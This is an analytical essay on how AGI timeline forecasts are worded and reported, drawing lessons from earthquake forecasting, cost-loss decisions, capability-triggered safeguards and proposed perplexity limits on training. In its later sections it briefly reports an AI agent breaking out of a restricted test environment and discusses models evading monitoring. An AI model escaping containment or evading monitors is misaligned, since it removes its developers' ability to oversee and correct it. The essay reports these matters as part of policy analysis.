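| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast two to three years later, and Lifland moved his three to four years later. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year had hardly changed and was still around 2028 or 2029. Marketing AI Institute reported that some sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, still treated the revision as a victory. That was premature, because 2027 hadn't started and moving a median later doesn't mean that a prediction has failed.

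On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. He had actually moved it from 2028 to December 2030, and his group had since published earlier dates in April and again in August. Four weeks after the article, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier once more.

### Choosing what to say

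A forecaster can choose which part of her distribution to give journalists, though she can't control what they write. The table shows what the forecaster with a median wait of ten years could truthfully say.

| Format | Her statement about AGI | Chance that the date passes without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Most likely in 3.7 years | 84% |
| 10% date | 10% chance within 2.8 years | 90% |
| Median | Even odds within 10 years | 50% |
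| Three quantiles | 25%, 50% and 75% chances within 5, 10 and 20 years | 75%, 50% and 25% |
| Sentence | Could come within 5 years, probably will within 15 | 76% and 34% |

Forecasters usually summarize their AGI timelines with a median, which treats early and late arrival evenly and makes forecasts easy to compare. Toby Ord objects that the median hides the width of the distribution. He thinks that if Kokotajlo had summed up his early 2026 forecast as "four years", almost everyone would have taken him to mean three to five, though his 80% interval was far wider. Ord adds that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

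Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. In the interview, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because both distributions have long right tails, so the difference between the medians is not the median difference.

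The case for using the mode is that a scenario needs a date, and a detailed story is easier to criticise than a probability curve. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one reader compared it to planning a project, where someone might expect the work to take six months, allowing for delays, but list steps that add up to four. Another reader still found the choice of 2027 a bit disingenuous, since Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One of the co-authors replied that a mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about using it. By that standard the choice was probably acceptable, but *AI 2027* should have explained it from the start.

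A story that follows the most likely outcome every month will also leave out very surprising events, even when at least one is likely over the whole period. Lifland illustrated this with a 3% monthly chance of such an event. It is unlikely in any given month, but the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%.

*AI Risk timelines* (2026) argues for leading with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. If AGI could cause human extinction, the argument goes, governments should act before the risk becomes substantial, just as they would if astronomers saw a 10% chance that aliens would land this year. The post treats this date as the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence and places it in 2026, because the 80% interval from a combination of public forecasts began in 2027. One reader objected that some of those forecasts define AGI by a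 few tests, such as school mathematics and a video game, that a harmless system could pass. Another reader put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000.

Forecasters also tend to agree more about early dates than late ones. In August, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters gave 10% dates for the Automated Coder that were within five months of each other, while their 90% dates were up to forty years apart. Some of this agreement is automatic, because none of them could name a date in the past. A 10% date is still very useful to planners, but if a journalist reports it without the "10%", a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look wrong nine times out of ten.

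Another reader of Ord's essay suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, or five percentiles for more detail. American universities already report the range covering the middle half of their students' entrance-exam scores, and teenagers and their parents seem to understand it. The reader who had asked for advice doubted that this would work outside America, and thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. The range between the 25th and 75th percentiles also leaves out half the probability, so someone who hears "5 to 20 years" may not realise there is a one in four chance of AGI arriving sooner.

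The same reader had been telling friends that the date could well be between 2030 and 2040, but most of them found this vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying instead that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This wording gives an early date and a late one without statistics, and it makes the uncertainty explicit, which Ord thinks many audiences appreciate. The reader thought it could work for policymakers but less well for friends.

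The right wording also depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. The experts on the LEAP panel gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though under a demanding definition, so "probably before 2040" misdescribes their view. "Can't rule out" is far too weak for anyone who gives a 65% chance before 2028. When Enzo Boschi said at L'Aquila that he couldn't completely rule out a great earthquake, he meant that one was improbable. Ord's sentence would be clearer with a number, such as his own estimate of about a 1 in 5 chance within five years.

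Company leaders' forecasts have the same problem. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said a similar milestone would "possibly" arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but that its wording is inconsistent. Nobody can fairly score forecasts worded so inconsistently. A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested a fixed vocabulary, with each expression standing for an agreed range of probabilities.

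Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project describes a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about milestones in two ways. One version gave a year and asked for the probability of arrival by then, and the other gave a probability and asked for the year. Someone with a settled probability distribution would give matching answers, but the two versions produced very different ones. This suggests that many experts have no fixed distribution in mind. The survey did not test how the public understands forecasts, but there is little reason to expect less practiced readers to do better.

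### False alarms and false reassurance

Ord expects *AI 2027* to cause trouble when 2027 comes, because many people heard of it and many outlets reported it as a precise prediction. If AGI takes another decade, people who warn about AI may have lost influence by then because their warnings seem discredited. He therefore advises them to be less willing to say things that will look foolish if AGI comes late. One reader thought a date from 2028 to 2030 would have been safer for the title. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

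A forecaster's loss of credibility should depend on the probability they gave. In the interview, Lifland put Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. If 2027 had passed without AGI, that would have favoured a sceptic who gave it no chance over Kokotajlo by only 1.25 to one. If AGI had arrived, it would have favoured Kokotajlo over a sceptic at 1% by 20 to one. Forecasters stand to lose more credibility on the November forecasts. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, that will favour a sceptic who gave it no chance over a forecaster who now gives 65% by almost three to one.

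Most people will not do this calculation. They will remember a year and count the forecast as wrong if the predicted event hasn't happened by the end of it. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause in 2027 would make it impossible to test them. The forecasters could reasonably say so, but it would sound like an excuse to anyone who missed the condition.

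Forecasts that put AGI too late attract less criticism because no predicted date passes to show that they were wrong. Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060. If AGI arrives in 2030, that median will have been off by thirty years, and the title of *AI 2027* by three. Yet newspapers covered the small shift to later dates and not the much larger shifts to earlier dates that preceded it. Todd found that most groups had underestimated recent progress, so predicting too late is at least as common an error as predicting too early.

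The harm from false reassurance also comes all at once. After a false alarm, forecasters can explain themselves and try again, although officials may already have spent money or restricted a useful technology. People who were falsely reassured about AGI will find out when it arrives, too late for any preparation that takes years. In L'Aquila, where officials had reassured residents before the 2009 earthquake, the authorities could at least improve their warnings before the next one.

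This does not justify exaggerating. If a calibrated forecaster announces a 10% chance for the coming year, five years running, there is a 59% chance that all five years will pass without the event. If her audience took each announcement as a prediction that the event would happen, it will probably ignore the sixth and be falsely reassured. She can defend her record better if she stated the 10% every time.

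### The lessons of L'Aquila

AI forecasters already come fairly close to issuing the regular bulletins that Thomas Jordan's commission recommended for earthquakes. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates and published further ones in August and November. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025, and added a correction when more data arrived. The LEAP panel repeats its surveys, and Metaculus shows its community's forecasts continuously.

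But these bulletins are harder to compare than weekly earthquake probabilities. The AI Futures Project replaced its superhuman coder with the easier Automated Coder, began excluding deliberate slowdowns in August, and focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher in November. Each change had a good reason, but together they make it hard for an occasional reader to tell whether the danger has risen or the question has changed. The updates also depend on a few private organisations that could stop at any time. No public institute has a standing duty to calculate the odds for AGI, as Italy's geophysics institute does for earthquakes, and no independent panel checks them, as the commission wanted for Italy.

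Forecasters mostly avoid yes-or-no answers in their graphs and tables, but not always in their titles. Lifland and colleagues called their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though one of them puts the chance of AI at the level of top experts before 2028 as low as 35%. The group had spent a year correcting people who took 2027 as a prediction, and this title gives readers a much better reason to take it as one.

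AI forecasters have been less consistent about separating the adviser's job from the decision maker's. *AI 2027* kept to the adviser's job, and its foreword said it was not a recommendation. But in July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios, and the November update contains new probabilities and a call for a pause. A critic can now suspect the group of choosing its dates to support its campaign, as people already suspect company leaders of giving early dates to attract investors. The group's record is some defence, because in 2025 it moved its dates later even though that weakened the case for urgency.

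Forecasting is also harder to keep separate from deciding what to do when nobody else is responsible for the decision. Italy's scientists could report to a Civil Protection Department that had the power to act, though it used them badly in 2009. AI forecasters have no comparable office. Those who think the danger is close can either publish a probability and hope that somebody acts on it, or recommend a policy themselves and accept that some people will trust their numbers less.

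## What institutions can do without knowing the date

An institution can make many decisions well without knowing when AGI will arrive. For each precaution, it needs to know whether AGI is likely enough to make the precaution worth taking.

### When rival forecasts lead to the same decision

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AGI arrives within ten years, which has probability P. Buying it costs C whatever happens, while refusing costs P × L on average, so buying is cheaper if:

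P > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it for decisions such as when to salt a road before a possible frost.

One forecaster might put the chance of AGI within ten years at 3% and another at 30%. If AGI in that period would cause a $100 billion loss that a precaution could prevent, the expected loss is $3 billion on the first forecast and $30 billion on the second. Both forecasts support a precaution that costs $1 billion, and neither supports one that costs $50 billion. The disagreement matters only for precautions that cost between $3 billion and $30 billion.

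Suppose the precaution costs $10 billion. On average, buying it loses $7 billion if the 3% forecast is right, and forgoing it loses $20 billion if the 30% forecast is right. An official who can't tell which forecast is right should buy the precaution if she thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that it is the 30% one.

Few precautions work perfectly. If the $1 billion precaution had only a one in four chance of preventing the loss, it would save $0.75 billion on average at 3% and $7.5 billion at 30%, so the forecasters would disagree about whether it was worth buying. Doubts about whether a precaution works can therefore matter as much as doubts about the date. P also has to be the probability of the loss. If the loss happens only when AGI arrives and goes badly, two officials with the same timelines could still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how likely AGI is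 to go badly.

Japan's two probabilities for a Nankai Trough earthquake, 60–90% or higher and 20–50%, mostly lead to the same decisions, because a town that would build an evacuation tower at 20% would also build it at 90%. In July 2025 the government set a goal of cutting the worst-case death toll by 80% over ten years, through evacuation facilities, stronger buildings and better drills. The earthquake committee published the two ranges that September, but Science Japan points out that the danger had not changed.

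### Waiting for better evidence

An official who is unsure whether the figure is 3% or 30% may prefer to wait until she knows more. Waiting saves money if later evidence shows that the precaution is unnecessary, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime. The table gives her average cost over ten years, in billions of dollars, for the $10 billion precaution. It assumes that the hazard is constant and that the precaution works as soon as she buys it.

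| Choice | If 3% is right | If 30% is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never buy | 3 | 30 | 16.5 |
| Wait two years, learn which is right, then decide | 3 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then buy | 10.5 | 16.2 | 13.4 |

If two years are enough to show which forecaster is right, waiting is slightly cheaper than buying now. If she learns nothing in that time, she has accepted two years of risk for no benefit. Even perfect evidence is not worth waiting for if it takes more than about two years and three months to arrive.

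Toby Ord doubts that anyone will know when AGI is coming until it has almost arrived, when only crude responses will be possible. He also warns officials against treating the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever plausible date suits them. An official who did so would be like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Evidence can also arrive quickly but too late for institutions to prepare. Between August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved to expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An official waiting for a clear sign could reasonably have taken this change as one. But if her precaution took three years to set up, it would not be ready until 2029.

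She can reduce this problem by doing the slow, cheap parts of the work first. Drafting a law or recruiting a few specialists costs much less than the full precaution, and it shortens the delay if she later decides to go ahead.

### Standing measures and alerts

A building code applies all the time, so engineers don't need to know when an earthquake will come. If a fault ruptures at a constant average rate of once a century, a building with a fifty-year life has a 39% chance of facing at least one earthquake. Ignoring interest, strengthening the building is worth up to 39% of the loss it would prevent in an earthquake.

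An evacuation protects people only while it lasts. In an ordinary week, the chance of an earthquake on the same fault is about 0.02%. Even if a swarm of tremors made this a hundred times higher, a week's evacuation would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 2% of the loss it would prevent. Officials who might order one need an up-to-date probability and the agreed thresholds that the L'Aquila commission recommended.

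Earthquake alerts are much less developed than building codes. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* reports that a commission studied six countries with a high earthquake risk and found that none had systematically worked out what people should do when the probability of an earthquake is far above normal but still low.

Several proposed AI policies are meant to operate continuously. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. These measures would be useful for models that companies already sell, so a government could justify them even if it thought AGI was forty years away.

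But standing measures for AI will probably go out of date faster than building codes. Earthquakes in 2060 will shake buildings in much the same way as they do now, but a test written for today's AI models may be useless for the models of 2030. A government that adopts such tests has to keep paying people to rewrite them.

Alerts for AGI are harder to set up. Forecasters already publish probabilities several times a year, but governments have not agreed on what they would do if the probability reached 10% or 50%, or on whose forecast and which definition of AGI would count. Agreement would be easier before a threshold is close, while nobody knows exactly who would bear the burden of the response.

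### Planning for early or late arrival

Governments, charities and researchers also have to choose between work that pays off soon and work that takes years. Ord wants most of the world to hedge more against early arrival, since people will be least prepared if AGI comes soon. That means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already specialise in the risks of AI have hedged too far and are neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

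Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. On his forecast, the book has about a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once worried that AGI was too close for him to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on risks to humanity's survival, but he is now glad he wrote it. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

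Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but replied that most people should focus on early arrival. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks the same effort reduces the danger more when it is aimed at early dates, because fewer people are working on the problem now, less will have changed by the time the work is needed, and he expects early arrival to be more dangerous. He thinks work aimed at early dates will usually still be useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI comes early.

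The two positions can be compared with a simple model. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives within five years. A quick project is worth k if it does and t if it doesn't. A slow project is worth V if AGI takes longer than five years and nothing otherwise. The slow project is better on average if:

V > t + k × p / (1 − p)

The table sets t at 0.5, so the quick project keeps some value if AGI comes late.

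| Chance of AGI within 5 years | Value of the quick project if AGI comes early (k) | Value the slow project needs if AGI comes late (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

With Ord's probability, a slow project needs to be only moderately good, even if early work has three times the leverage. If the probability is 1 in 2 and the leverage is the same, the project needs to be nearly three times as good as that. Ord says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than the next best, so some slow projects would be good enough even then.

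The two men's probabilities are closer than they look, because AI could automate AI research some time before it transforms the world. Ord also gave his 1 in 5 before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anyone who now expects AGI sooner should discount the book by more than 20%.

Greenblatt's claim that early work transfers well is more convincing for some projects than for others. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies, the core technologies and the balance of power between the United States and China could all be different. A safety technique designed for one company's current models might no longer work by then, but people who learned to test AI systems in 2027 would probably still be useful.

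Both men acknowledge counterarguments. Ord says that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the argument that much of the work should go into improving the long-term future rather than just avoiding disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AGI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either part, but he is very unsure.

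Another reader of Ord's essay disagreed that specialists were hedging enough against early dates. He thought there was too much work on making AI safe and too little on delaying AGI, and that research on AI's other problems almost never explained how anyone would solve them if AGI came soon.

A large funder can pay for both long and quick projects without settling when AGI will arrive, and the first few projects in a neglected area are usually worth more than the hundredth in a crowded one. A single researcher deciding between a book and a quick project has a harder choice, because half a book is worth very little.

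### Rules triggered by capability

An institution can also tie a precaution to what AI can do. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, then the developer will put certain safeguards in place before continuing development or release. Several companies have published frameworks of this kind. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators can have some novices simulate the key steps with the model and others without it, and measure how much the model helps.

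The commitment works the same way whether the ability appears in 2027 or in 2045. But the developer still has to forecast how fast abilities will grow. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every five months, the rate Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift, and evaluators test models every six months. A model that was just below the limit at one test could be at 2.3 times the limit by the next. If the safeguards then take a year to build, ability will have grown about twelvefold since the last test the model passed. The developer therefore has to set the limit well below the dangerous level, start on the safeguards early or be willing to stop while it builds them.

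On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a much broader rule that would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It said that its own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment, had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

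The proposal left out most of what a working rule would need. It did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for violations, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Whether perplexity can mark the limit

OpenAI did suggest a measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued a week earlier that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

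loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as built mostly on the skill of prediction, so he expects better prediction to bring new abilities, including some that nobody is testing for. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. That milestone might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

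Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

One problem with limiting pre-training loss is that developers could easily game the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument that a company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and that this would cost almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter.

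Kaplan also objects that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. The proposed measure covers only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o, which had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

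His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honest companies would have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, the numerator of the formula might be 100 for both. But if one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second company appears much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, and Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could make a shared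 test.

Gaming of a perplexity limit is a more serious problem, but it may be manageable. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors would probably catch the obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by giving a model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They admit it could be unclear whether a company had cheated or adopted a new training method. They still think a limit would be better than none, if an independent body judged compliance.

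Larsen and colleagues worry more that, during a pause, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not yet use. If someone stole those algorithms, or the limit were lifted, AI could quickly become as capable as it would have been without the pause. They would therefore also restrict research on new algorithms. They argue that even a temporary limit could be worthwhile if the benefit of the extra time outweighed the harm from faster progress afterwards.

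Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger than loss is, but they can be very hard to measure. Estimates of how much AI helps programmers have ranged from almost nothing to a factor of four. Both companies would also have to obey any limit they agreed on, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose the measure.

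Whichever measure is chosen, it would still be unclear when a company may go past the limit. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, or is likely to find out soon. If so, companies would have to stay at the limit indefinitely or accept weak evidence. He would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before they use new models.

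Amodei has proposed a waiting period that requires neither a date nor a capability score. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If a company takes six months to develop each model and can't start on the next until the wait is over, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about 50% longer, and a 14-day wait about 8% longer. If AI shortened development to one month, a 90-day wait would make the cycle four times as long. The rule would therefore have the most effect when AI was speeding up its own development, without anyone having to predict when that would happen. The real slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

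### Plans that work under many models

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on the probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it for problems such as managing water supplies. An analyst tests each plan in many possible futures, looks for those where it fails, changes the plan to fix the worst failures, and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

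The table shows a small invented case. Each score is the percentage of avoidable harm that a plan prevents.

| Plan | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 12 years | AGI in 40 years | Largest gap from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Building institutions | 5 | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| Some of each | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The mixed plan never scores highest, but it is always within 20 points of the best plan, so someone who had no idea when AGI would arrive could reasonably choose it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of plan.

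The result depends on which plans the analyst includes. Suppose someone adds a drastic plan that scores 100 if AGI arrives in three years and zero otherwise. Nobody using this method would choose it, because it falls 80 points behind the best plan in the last column. But it raises the best score for a three-year arrival to 100, so the mixed plan's largest gap rises to 60, the same as for emergency measures. The analyst must also choose which futures to test, and a plan can look robust only because nobody thought of a future in which it fails.

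The method still relies partly on probabilities. When AGI in 12 years and AGI in 40 years are equally likely, the mixed plan has the highest average score only if the chance of AGI in three years is between 30% and 60%. An official who puts that chance at 10% would expect the mixed plan to prevent 58% of the harm on average, and building institutions to prevent 68%. She may still prefer the mixed plan because she distrusts her estimate, accepting an average ten points lower in return for protection if the estimate is wrong.
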